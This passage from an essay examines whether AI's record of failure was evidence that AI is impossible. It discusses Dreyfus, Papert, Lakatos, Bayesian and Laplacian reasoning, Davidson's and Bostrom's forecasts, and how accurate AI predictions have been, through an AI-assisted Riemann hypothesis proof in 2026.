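The explanation must also add something to the facts it explains. Dreyfus held that machines fail at complex problems because they cannot tell the essential from the inessential. Bernard Williams, reviewing the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books, replied that solving a complex problem is already an exercise in telling one from the other. Dreyfus had therefore described the failure again without explaining it. His table of four kinds of activity was better because it implied which programs would succeed as well as which would fail, so other people could test it.

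In the *practical* version, critics argue that researchers should leave a line of research because it has stopped producing results. This advice can be right even if the goal is achievable, so it doesn't support the claim that nobody can build an intelligent machine. Critics who make this argument need a fair measure of progress and a better alternative to recommend.

### Who drew which conclusion

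Dreyfus explicitly rejected the deductive version. He wrote that showing the difficulties were "more than temporary" would require showing that machines have inherent limitations that people do not share. Yet near the end of the same paper he complained that it is hard to convince researchers who insist on a proof of impossibility. He wrote that anyone willing to accept empirical evidence that an effort was misdirected "has only to look at the promises and the results".

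These two passages are compatible, since one is about what machines can do and the other is about whether researchers were wasting their effort. Dreyfus blurred the two questions elsewhere. His argument about explicit facts, if it worked, would show that a boundary existed, but not where it was. He based his claim that the boundary was *near* on the slowdown in research and the failed predictions. This is the explanatory version of the argument from failure, but he did little to compare competing explanations.

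In Britain the best-known critic was James Lighthill, a mathematician who surveyed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. Lighthill (1972) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that "no part of the field" had produced discoveries with the major impact that researchers had promised. He found some respectable achievements in automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but was more discouraged by the robot-building that was supposed to connect the two. The practical version of the argument was the relevant one for the council, which had to decide on grant applications.

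McCarthy nevertheless counted Lighthill among the physicists who expect AI to be impossible. In a BBC debate, McCarthy asked why AI researchers should give up after twenty years when physicists had not mastered turbulence in a hundred. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, answered that the physicists should give up on turbulence. The BBC left this out of the broadcast, and McCarthy wondered whether Lighthill had meant it. If he did, the answer suggests that McCarthy had misclassified him, since a person can advise physicists to stop working on turbulence without believing that it has no explanation.

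McCarthy also used the figure of twenty years when he charged that Weizenbaum would give up on problems still unsolved after that time. Weizenbaum denied this, quoting his own book's statement that it would be wrong to argue that computers cannot do something "entirely on the grounds of our present ignorance". That statement clearly rejects the deductive version of the argument. But McCarthy's charge concerned the practical version, giving up, and a person could consistently accept Weizenbaum's warning and still want to stop the research.

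When McCarthy conceded this point, he described the disputed criticism as a complaint that AI had produced no *industrial* results in twenty years. That is a different complaint again, because research can progress for decades before industry can use the results. In the same reply, McCarthy showed that he was willing to learn from a record of failure when it concerned a single idea. His rule of thumb was that if one of his ideas had not won acceptance in about ten years, he could usually find something wrong with it, or at least something grossly incomplete.

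Weizenbaum came closer to the strong conclusion in the 1980s, when The New York Review of Books published his review of a book about Japan's plans for intelligent computers. He wrote that the ambition to extend machines to the whole range of human problems "remains as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". But if the ambition was absurd from the start, the later failures did not make it absurd. He also acknowledged much progress in getting computers to handle written words.

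It is hard to find a critic of the 1970s or 1980s who argued in print that AI was impossible *because* it had failed. The clearest examples are the unnamed scientists whom Good remembered from 1950, who reasoned inductively. Ordinary people often doubted AI for reasons that had nothing to do with its record of failure. Papert said that his Aunt Agatha was as sure as Dreyfus that machines could never be like her, because they do not love or make jokes.

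### A degenerating research programme

By 1992 symbolic AI had a much longer record, and Dreyfus drew a more careful conclusion from it. He wrote that the failure of AI based on facts and rules "does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible", since nobody had proved that it was. He called this approach a "degenerating research program".

The term comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who wanted to explain how scientists can reasonably keep a theory that conflicts with some of the evidence. He proposed judging a whole series of theories over time. In his account, a research programme has a *hard core* of assumptions that its members do not give up, and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is *degenerating* if the adjustments only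 accommodate difficulties that other people have already pointed out.

In symbolic AI, the hard core is the belief that a machine can be intelligent by manipulating symbols according to rules. Minsky's frames belong to the belt. Suppose a programmer writes a birthday-party frame so that a program can understand the story about Jack's kite. The frame is progress if the program then understands a dozen stories that the programmer never considered. But if each new story needs another frame, the research programme is degenerating, even though the program can handle more and more stories.

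Dreyfus used a looser definition, in which a programme starts with impressive results in a limited area, expands, runs into problems that its methods persistently fail to solve, and stagnates. Researchers then leave once a better alternative appears. He pointed out that *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on neural networks, had 6,000 advance orders in 1986 and later more than 45,000 sets in print. These figures are good evidence that researchers were moving to neural networks, but weaker evidence that they were right to, since scientists also follow fashions.

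Strom and Darden (1996) took the title of their review, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?*, from the charge that symbolic AI was a degenerating research programme. The title is broader than the charge, because Dreyfus and Dreyfus had treated brain modelling as a separate, rival programme. Both programmes used digital computers, but the stagnation of symbolic AI implied nothing about brain modelling.

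Lakatos also thought that a degenerating programme could recover, and that a scientist could reasonably stay with it while being honest about its record. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 proposal that every atom's weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Careful measurements seemed to refute it, since they put chlorine at about 35.5. A century later, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

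Neural networks are an example from AI. Their funding largely disappeared after 1969, and in 1975 the practical version of the argument would have implied that the few people still working on them should stop. Some carried on, and the revival that Dreyfus welcomed depended on them. So it may be a mistake for all researchers to leave a stagnant programme, even when it is sensible for most of them to do so.

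In 1992 Dreyfus said that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, but added that there was "no reason to think it could ever succeed". This went a little further than Lakatos would have allowed. It was reasonable as advice to a student choosing a subject, but the lack of a reason to expect success does not rule success out.

### Lead into gold

Dreyfus had made a similar case in 1965 by comparing AI with alchemy. He wrote that alchemists were so successful at distilling mercury from what looked like dirt that they spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold, and refused to believe that chemistry could not do it.

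A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around the nucleus but don't change the number of protons, so no sequence of them can turn one metal into the other. Nuclear reactions can remove protons. In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that near misses between lead nuclei had knocked out three protons at a time and produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. The gold weighed 29 trillionths of a gram in total.

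The alchemists' failures therefore did reflect a limit in principle, but only on what chemistry could do, and the goal was achievable by another method. Dreyfus acknowledged that "we did get gold from lead", though only after people had stopped working at the alchemists' level. His comparison supports a change of method, and anyone who uses it to show that AI is impossible ignores that eventual success.

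Repeated failure is better evidence that a method needs to change than of which change to make. Alchemists failed to make gold from other metals, and chemists failed for years to extract aluminium from its compounds. Humphry Davy tried to extract it in 1808 without success, and Hans Christian Ørsted managed it in 1825 with better chemistry. Nobody could have told from the failures alone that aluminium needed a better recipe and gold needed a different science. Dreyfus thought AI needed a different kind of machine, but a smaller change worked, since trained neural networks run on digital computers.

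Dreyfus also used alchemy to parody Feigenbaum and Feldman. They had seen no reason to suppose that machines would never reach human intelligence, because no evidence, argument or proof had revealed an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist's defence of the search for the philosopher's stone, which could supposedly turn any element into any other. The parody is fair, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible is a poor reason to expect it soon. Weizenbaum's "present ignorance" is likewise a poor reason to rule it out.

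### Flight and perpetual motion

People who distrust the argument from failure often cite the aeroplane. On 7 October 1903 an aircraft built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on its first trial. *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take mathematicians and mechanics between one million and ten million years to build. Langley failed again on 8 December, and the Wright brothers flew nine days later.

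The astronomer Simon Newcomb had offered a better argument than the record of crashes. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so a design that works for a small model may never carry a person. The geometry is correct, but it limits only the enlargement of a fixed design, and lift also depends on the wing's shape and the square of the speed. Builders could use lighter engines and better wings without breaking any law Newcomb had cited.

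Perpetual motion is the opposite case. Inventors tried for centuries to build a machine that would do work for ever without fuel, and all failed because such a machine would violate the law of conservation of energy. Physicists established that law in the 1840s from measurements of heat, electricity and mechanical work rather than from the inventors' failures, and it applies to every design, including those nobody has thought of. McCarthy's demand for theorems is therefore a little too strict, because a well-tested physical theory can also rule something out.

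Another difference between flight and perpetual motion is that birds fly, while no animal or natural process does work forever without a source of energy. AI resembles flight in this respect, since brains are intelligent and, as Dreyfus accepted, obey the laws of physics. He could correctly reply that this leaves open whether digital computers can be intelligent, but he would then need a theory that rules it out, as conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. His argument from explicit facts was an attempt at such a theory, but it did not succeed.

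Partial success is a less reliable guide. Langley's unmanned models flew more than half a mile in 1896, which was real progress towards carrying a person. An inventor seeking perpetual motion can also make a wheel spin for longer with each set of better bearings, perhaps for an hour instead of a minute. But better bearings only reduce the energy the wheel loses, and no reduction in losses can produce a gain. An observer without a theory could easily mistake the longer spins for progress.

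The strongest support for acting on a record of failure may be a decision the French Academy of Sciences made in 1775. It stopped examining designs for perpetual motion and solutions to three ancient geometry problems: doubling a cube, dividing any angle into three equal parts, and constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, all using only a ruler and compasses. Mathematicians did not prove the first two constructions impossible until 1837, or the third until 1882. All four tasks are impossible, and the Academy was right to stop before anyone had the geometrical proofs.

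The geometrical proofs of impossibility apply only to constructions with ruler and compasses. Archimedes had shown how to square the circle using a spiral some two thousand years earlier. As with alchemy, the failures were a sign that the tools were wrong.

### Papert on what counts as stagnation

All of this assumes that AI had stopped making progress, which Papert denied. He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus conflated: that AI has a limit somewhere, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was close. The existence of a limit would hardly matter to researchers unless somebody could say where it was. The claim that it was close depended heavily on the claim that research had stagnated, so Papert asked how Dreyfus had measured progress and how much progress would refute him.

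Dreyfus judged projects by the performance of the finished machine. A robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block, which made Dreyfus doubt that a robot could ever play ping-pong. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow kind of electronic eye because it made their programs easier to write and change. The time fell to a tenth while Dreyfus's paper was in press, but Papert thought that even this improvement meant nothing, because the experiment was meant to study methods of seeing.

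He compared this with aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole aircraft, but by the 1960s a metallurgist who could not build or fly an aeroplane might solve one of the field's main problems. An observer who counted only new flying machines would think the metallurgist had achieved nothing.

This is a good warning, but it could excuse almost anything. A field that produces only technical studies may be maturing, or it may be lost. Alchemists also had an elaborate technical literature. Sooner or later the studies have to lead to better machines. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, resisted one such test when he answered Lighthill's disappointment with computer chess. He saw no way to set a date after which the lack of a master-level program would make AI as a whole a disappointment. Without any date, however, no amount of failure could count against the field. McCarthy did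 accept a test of his own, and lost a £250 bet that chess programs would be much better by 1978.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus's evidence was old. Most of it came from a 1963 anthology of early papers. A history of physics could leave out the latest decade without much harm, but AI was barely more than a decade old. Reading only about a field's first experiments makes it look as if progress stopped after the early successes.

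Papert also objected that Dreyfus generalised from one failed algorithm to every possible one. Newell and Simon published the difficulties they had met with particular programs, and Dreyfus treated these as obstacles for all programs. Optimists could make the same mistake. McCarthy wrote in his review of Lighthill that master-level chess would take more than better searching, because programs would first need to recognise the patterns that correspond to chess ideas. In 1983 the program Belle earned a master's rating mainly by searching faster on purpose-built hardware.

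Papert also argued that even if the failures showed that a task was beyond the machines of the time, a far larger computer, perhaps a million times larger, might still manage it. Dreyfus never considered that possibility. Whether the larger computer would succeed depends on the method it uses. A chess program that examines all thirty legal moves at each turn can look only about four turns further ahead on a machine a million times faster. If it examines just the five most promising moves at each turn, it can look between eight and nine turns further.

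Papert listed shortages of money and people as barriers, along with mathematical limits and lack of knowledge. He thought that intelligence depended on a lot of knowledge, so an intelligent program might need a hundred years of one person's labour, or a memory of a billion bits. Nobody had tried anything on that scale. Each of the experiments Dreyfus discussed had taken less programming than creating a new computer language.

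Papert found it almost perverse to attach any importance to the failure of small experiments. Someone who thought AI was easy might be surprised when one failed. But Dreyfus thought AI was impossible on a digital computer, and Papert thought it was possible but an enormous task, so both should have expected small experiments to fail. The failures therefore could not help anyone choose between their views, which is the most damaging objection to the explanatory version of the argument as Dreyfus used it in 1965.

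### The first-step fallacy

The opposite error is to infer from an early success that complete success will follow. Bar-Hillel identified this error in work on machine translation and called it the fallacy of the first step. Dreyfus quotes a passage in which Bar-Hillel recalled that researchers solved many problems in the first year and came to believe that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed".

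A program that seems nine-tenths finished may still have most of the work ahead of it. Suppose a program translates 90 per cent of words correctly and its errors are independent. It will get a twenty-word sentence entirely right only about 12 per cent of the time, since 0.9 to the twentieth power is about 0.12. To get 90 per cent of such sentences right, it must reduce its errors from one word in ten to about one in two hundred.

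Dreyfus illustrated the same mistake with his man in the tree. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and the climber is making progress by that definition. One program they included answered questions about baseball results in a very restricted vocabulary. They described it as an important initial step towards discovering how people understand language. Dreyfus's 2012 article *A History of First Step Fallacies* traced the pattern through later waves of AI, including work inspired by his own favourite philosophers.

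In his review for The New York Review of Books, Williams identified the assumption behind it, which was that moving from simple problems to complex ones is just a matter of more of the same. Dreyfus was right that researchers needed evidence for this assumption, but wrong to suppose that it was generally false. It proved largely true in chess, where Deep Blue was a distant descendant of the search programs of the 1950s and owed much of its strength to examining more positions. It was false in translation, because the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s contributed almost nothing to the neural networks that eventually succeeded. Both fields had quick early successes followed by years of disappointment, so an observer could not have told from that record alone in which field the assumption held.

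Minsky's opinions show how a record of failure can reasonably raise an estimate of a problem's difficulty. In 1967, when programs were improving quickly, he predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1982, after years of trouble with common sense, he told a reporter that creating artificial intelligence was "one of the hardest" problems "science has ever undertaken", as Dreyfus recounts. He now thought the problem was much harder, but he still regarded it as one for science to solve.

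## How much a record of failure should count

After the fifteen years that changed Minsky's mind, other people might have concluded that AI was impossible, or seen no reason to change their view. Probability theory can show how much each of them should have changed their view, which depends mostly on how soon they had expected success.

### Four decades without success

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is a procedure for revising beliefs when new evidence arrives. One gives each hypothesis a probability, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

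Suppose that in 1960 someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that human-level AI is impossible by any method. She also thinks that if it is possible, researchers have a 10 per cent chance of achieving it in each decade. Four decades then pass without success.

She can work out what to believe now by imagining 1,000 research fields that all look to her as AI did in 1960. In 200 of them the goal is impossible, so all 200 will still be failing in 2000. In the other 800 the goal is possible, and each decade a tenth of those still failing reach it. That leaves 720 after ten years, then 648, 583 and finally 525. In total 725 fields are still failing in 2000, and the goal is impossible in 200 of them, so forty years of failure should raise her probability that the goal is impossible from 20 per cent to 28 per cent.

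The result changes greatly if she had expected something different in 1960:

| Chance of success per decade, if AI is possible | Chance of four failed decades, if AI is possible | Probability in 2000 that AI is impossible | Chance of success in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 21% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 66% | 28% | 7% |
| 50% | 6% | 80% | 10% |

Failure counts heavily only for someone who expected early success. Decades of failure would greatly surprise someone who had given the field an even chance of succeeding in each decade, and impossibility is one way to explain that failure. Someone who expected the work to take centuries would learn almost nothing from it.

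The last column is less obvious. The person who had expected early success is now the most doubtful that AI is possible, yet she still gives the next decade the best chance, because she thinks that if AI can be built at all, it won't take long. "Probably impossible" is therefore not a stronger form of "probably not soon".

The starting figure of 20 per cent is invented, but the conclusion does not depend on it. With a 10 per cent chance per decade, someone who began 50 per cent sure that AI was impossible would end 60 per cent sure. Someone who began at 20 per cent would need about 410 years of unbroken failure to become 95 per cent sure.

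Most people are also unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose somebody starts with a 20 per cent probability that AI is impossible, 40 per cent that it is easy (an even chance of success in each decade) and 40 per cent that it is hard (a 1 per cent chance in each decade). After four failed decades, "easy" has dropped to 4 per cent, while "impossible" has risen to 33 per cent and "hard" to 63 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the probability that "easy" lost has gone to "hard". Minsky likewise went from thinking the problem was easy to thinking it was hard.

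All these calculations use the same chance of success for every decade. But if the task was too large for anybody to finish by 2000, Papert's point about small experiments applies to all four decades, and the probability that the task is impossible stays at 20 per cent.

### The rule of succession

Bayes' rule cannot supply the chance of success per decade, but the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a method for someone who has no idea what it is. He imagined a person who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace initially treated every possible daily chance of a sunrise, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. He then applied Bayes' rule and found that the probability of a sunrise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the proportion of days with a sunrise if the person had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

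This *rule of succession* also applies to failures. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 30 years of failed AI research, that chance is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

The chance of failing for another 30 years is 31/32 × 32/33 × 33/34 and so on up to 60/61. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 31/61, or about 51 per cent. The chance of at least one success in those 30 years is therefore about 49 per cent. In general, after a long run of failures, the rule gives roughly even odds of success over another period of the same length.

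Laplace's rule can never lead to the conclusion that success is impossible, however long the run of failures. Laplace spread his initial belief evenly over every chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent, so a chance of exactly zero got no share. Bayes' rule updates each share by multiplying it, so a share of zero stays at zero. With each failure, someone using Laplace's rule becomes more confident that success is unlikely next year, but remains certain that it will come eventually.

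That is an assumption of the method, not evidence that AI is feasible. Applied to 500 years of failed perpetual-motion machines, Laplace's rule gives about an even chance that somebody will build a working one in the next 500. This is absurd, given the conservation of energy, but the rule is only for people who know nothing except the record, and hardly anyone knows so little about AI.

### Davidson's forecast

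Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to improve on Laplace's rule by adding a little knowledge. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when to expect *artificial general intelligence*. He defined this as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and whose only news was a yearly update on how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded.

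Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years of failure up to 2020, gives about a 20 per cent chance of success by 2036. Davidson distrusted this figure because the same rule implies that researchers had an even chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance in their first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of a year as the length of a trial, and rises to 99 per cent if each trial is a month.

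Davidson's remedy was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. In the simplest version of his method, a first-year chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failed years. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, so 64 failed years cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66. With Davidson's preferred N of 300, the same 64 failures cut it only from 1/300 to 1/364. An ambitious project seldom succeeds in any given year, so one year's failure is weak evidence against it.

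He chose 300 by comparing AI with other kinds of difficult work, including 11 great advances in science and technology that had taken a median of 75 years. He called all these comparisons fairly weak and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. With N at 300, the chance of success by 2036 is about 4 per cent. It rose to 8 per cent when he counted trials by researchers' labour instead of years, and to 15 per cent when he counted them by computing power, because both were growing fast and the coming years would contain more trials. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

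Unlike Laplace, Davidson allowed for the possibility that AI cannot be built. He gave impossibility an initial probability of 20 per cent and found that 64 years of failure raised it to 21 per cent if the chance of success in the first year was 1/1,000, 29 per cent if it was 1/100 and 67 per cent if it was 1/10. He considered the rise to 67 per cent implausibly large and took it as a reason to reject a first-year chance as high as 1/10. This is sensible for someone asking what it was reasonable to expect in 1956, but anyone who did expect success that quickly should accept the large increase.

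Davidson concluded that the failures up to 2020 could not by themselves justify putting the chance of success by 2036 much below 5 per cent. A person who put it at 1 per cent must have believed from the start that the work would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Such a belief might be correct, but it needs a defence other than the lack of success since 1956.

Davidson responded to the objection that a method so forgiving of failure might also favour alchemy by arguing that the inputs would be different. People began trying to turn lead into gold much earlier, and the initial probability that it is impossible should be higher than for AI, since human beings already show that a generally intelligent system can exist.

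Critics have objected to treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated summary of the method, denied that AI research ever had a clear-cut "first trial" and called the approach useless. Nobody could have built a general intelligence in 1957, even with luck. Davidson had tried to meet this objection with a version in which researchers must solve several separate problems, which makes early success very unlikely. When he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, his 4 per cent forecast for 2036 rose to about 5 per cent with two problems and 7 per cent with a hundred. Early failures count for even less in this version because they were to be expected.

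A more serious weakness, which Davidson listed himself, is that the method ignores how close researchers are to the goal. In 2021 this probably made his forecast for the next few years too high. When he ruled out success before 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent. By the end of 2026 the same omission made the forecast too low, because programs had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Those proofs are much better evidence about AI's prospects than a count of unsuccessful years.

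### Computers with the power of an insect

Davidson asked how much failure should count if nobody knows what caused it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) thought AI had failed in the past because researchers' computers were far too slow. He gave this explanation in a section of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* titled "Why the past failure of AI is no argument against its future success".

He gave two estimates of how much computing a human brain does. The higher one multiplies 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The lower one, 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec compared the human retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job of finding edges, worked out how much computing each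 nerve cell does, and scaled this up to the whole brain.

For decades AI researchers worked with machines that performed about 10<sup>6</sup> operations a second, a capacity Bostrom compared to that of an insect's brain. Even on Moravec's estimate, they needed a computer a hundred million times faster to match the human brain.

This explanation has an obvious difficulty. Computers improved enormously between the 1960s and the 1990s, so AI should have improved with them. Moravec, whom Bostrom quotes, answered that researchers' budgets had shrunk as fast as computing became cheaper:

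| Period | Price of a typical machine for AI research |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 |
| 1990s | A few thousand dollars |

Between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, the price of an AI researcher's machine fell to a thousandth. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, so the two changes cancelled out and researchers were still using machines that performed about a million instructions a second. Then budgets could hardly fall any further. Personal computers reached 10 million instructions a second in 1993 and more than 100 million in 1997. Moravec noted that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving cars across the country.

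If he was right, the failures of the 1970s and 1980s are very weak evidence of what a computer can do. Chess supports his view somewhat, because people did pay for much faster machines to play it. Chess programs kept improving through the 1980s, and Belle and Deep Blue both owed much of their strength to special hardware.

Bostrom's explanation also implied that progress would resume when computers became fast enough, and postscripts to his paper allow a partial test of this. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but that he knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he wrote that there still seemed to have been none, so hardware at Moravec's estimate, the lower one, was not enough.

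This does not refute his forecast, because he had warned that such machines might take up to another decade to reach AI researchers, and that the researchers would also need to learn more about how brains work. His "wild guess" was that this would take fifteen years. But the postscripts count against his claim in the conclusion that the cause of the stagnation was "no longer present". By his own figures, the cause was still present when he wrote. The world's fastest computer in December 1997 had about a seventieth of the speed he thought necessary, and a good personal computer had a millionth.

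Bostrom's estimates also covered only how fast a brain runs. A brain needs years of experience before it can do much, and so would a machine that learned at the same speed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Blue Gene/L would have needed about twelve years to do that many. A computer like those Moravec described, at a million operations a second, would have needed about three billion. Nobody in 1975 could have trained a modern language model, even with complete instructions for building one.

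The later history therefore supports the general idea that researchers lacked computing power, though not the date that Bostrom's lower estimate suggested. Astral Codex Ten attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 mainly to computing power. It discusses a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which compared the growth of computing power with several guesses, some based on the brain, about how much a general intelligence would need. Her premises held up well, but the date she forecast, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, which shows that it can be hard to predict when an obstacle will disappear even after identifying it.

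Better methods also mattered. Bostrom correctly expected machines to learn from experience instead of relying on facts entered by hand. But he thought *backpropagation*, a procedure that adjusts a network's connections by working backwards from its errors, would not work well beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. Researchers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections.

### Is it no argument at all?

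Bostrom's title claims too much. Failure would be no evidence of impossibility only if people could be certain that the hardware had ruled out success. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent probability that AI is impossible and is 80 per cent sure that the hardware ruled out success. They also think that if AI was possible and the hardware was adequate, each decade had an even chance of success. Four failed decades would then raise their probability of impossibility to about 24 per cent. Without the hardware explanation, the same failures would raise it to 80 per cent.

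It is also reasonable to give less credit to an explanation that people offer only after a failure. In 1955 McCarthy and his colleagues thought that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not the speed or memory of computers. Anyone who agreed with them at the time could not later dismiss forty years of failure by saying that everyone had known the computers were too slow. The hardware explanation deserves more credit today because it has since passed a test. Programs got much better as researchers got much more computing power.

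Even if the failures showed almost nothing about whether AI was possible, Bostrom concluded from them that it was harder than some of its pioneers had thought. He also counted them against particular methods. He cited more than a decade of work on Cyc and doubted that such an approach would persuade sceptics. He was cautious about dates too, and in the 2008 postscript he put the chance of machines far more intelligent than people by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

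### What forecasters expected

Sceptics can appeal to failed forecasts as well as failed projects. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts partly because he had encountered the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped, and that people should allow for this when judging new predictions.

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compiled the largest collection of early forecasts. They found 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed these in 2012, and Armstrong and colleagues summarised the results two years later. The dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of all the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whether they were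 made in the 1960s or the 2000s.

These forecasts matter to the Bayesian calculation because the force of a failure depends on what people had reason to expect. Suppose somebody in 1960 thought there was a 20 per cent probability that AI was impossible and, trusting the experts, gave it an even chance of arriving in every twenty years if it was possible. By 2000, with no AI, the probability that it was impossible would have risen to 50 per cent. But if the experts' dates were little better than guesses, as Armstrong and colleagues concluded, there had never been a good reason to expect AI by 1980, and the missed dates are mainly evidence about the forecasters.

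Armstrong and colleagues attributed the poor results to the nature of the task. Experts judge well when they face the same kind of task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and a person who predicts AI in twenty years has neither advantage. This is as much a problem for sceptics as for optimists, because someone who says that AI will never arrive gets no feedback at all.

Forecasts about specific tasks over the next few years are easier to check and have done better. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged in 2023 that their predictions, taken together, had got the pace of progress about right. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence nevertheless found that most experts were surprised by the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. A group can be right on average about 32 milestones and still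 be surprised by the few that attract the most attention.

The forecasts for 2025 were fairly good too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7 per cent. The worst miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some people expected too much. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent.

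Over the following months, AI progress exceeded most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd thought that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

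Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by then.

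Todd's findings count against marking down every AI forecast because earlier ones were too optimistic, since doing so would have made most of these predictions worse. Marking every forecast up would be just as careless, because eighteen months is a short record and most of the results concern tests and revenue, which are easier to measure than general intelligence. Both habits apply the inductive version of the argument from failure to forecasts instead of machines.

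### A problem nobody could date

The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd gave only a 7 per cent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

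One of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Armstrong and colleagues had used it in 2014 as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come. They distinguished "grind", in which steady work and money bring fairly predictable results, from "insight", in which somebody must have a new idea. They argued that if building AI was like proving the Riemann hypothesis, forecasts of when it would arrive should have very wide margins of error.

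On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day.

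Armstrong and colleagues were right that the date would be hard to predict. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced an AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see even the weaker result proved in his lifetime and found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

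The rule of succession would not have helped. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 166 years, so the rule gave a chance of 1/168, or about 0.6 per cent, of a proof in 2026. One success does not prove that figure wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the figure was right only for someone who knew nothing except the number of failed years. Almost all of those years passed before mathematicians had a program like Claude, so the failures were weak evidence about what a mathematician could do with one.

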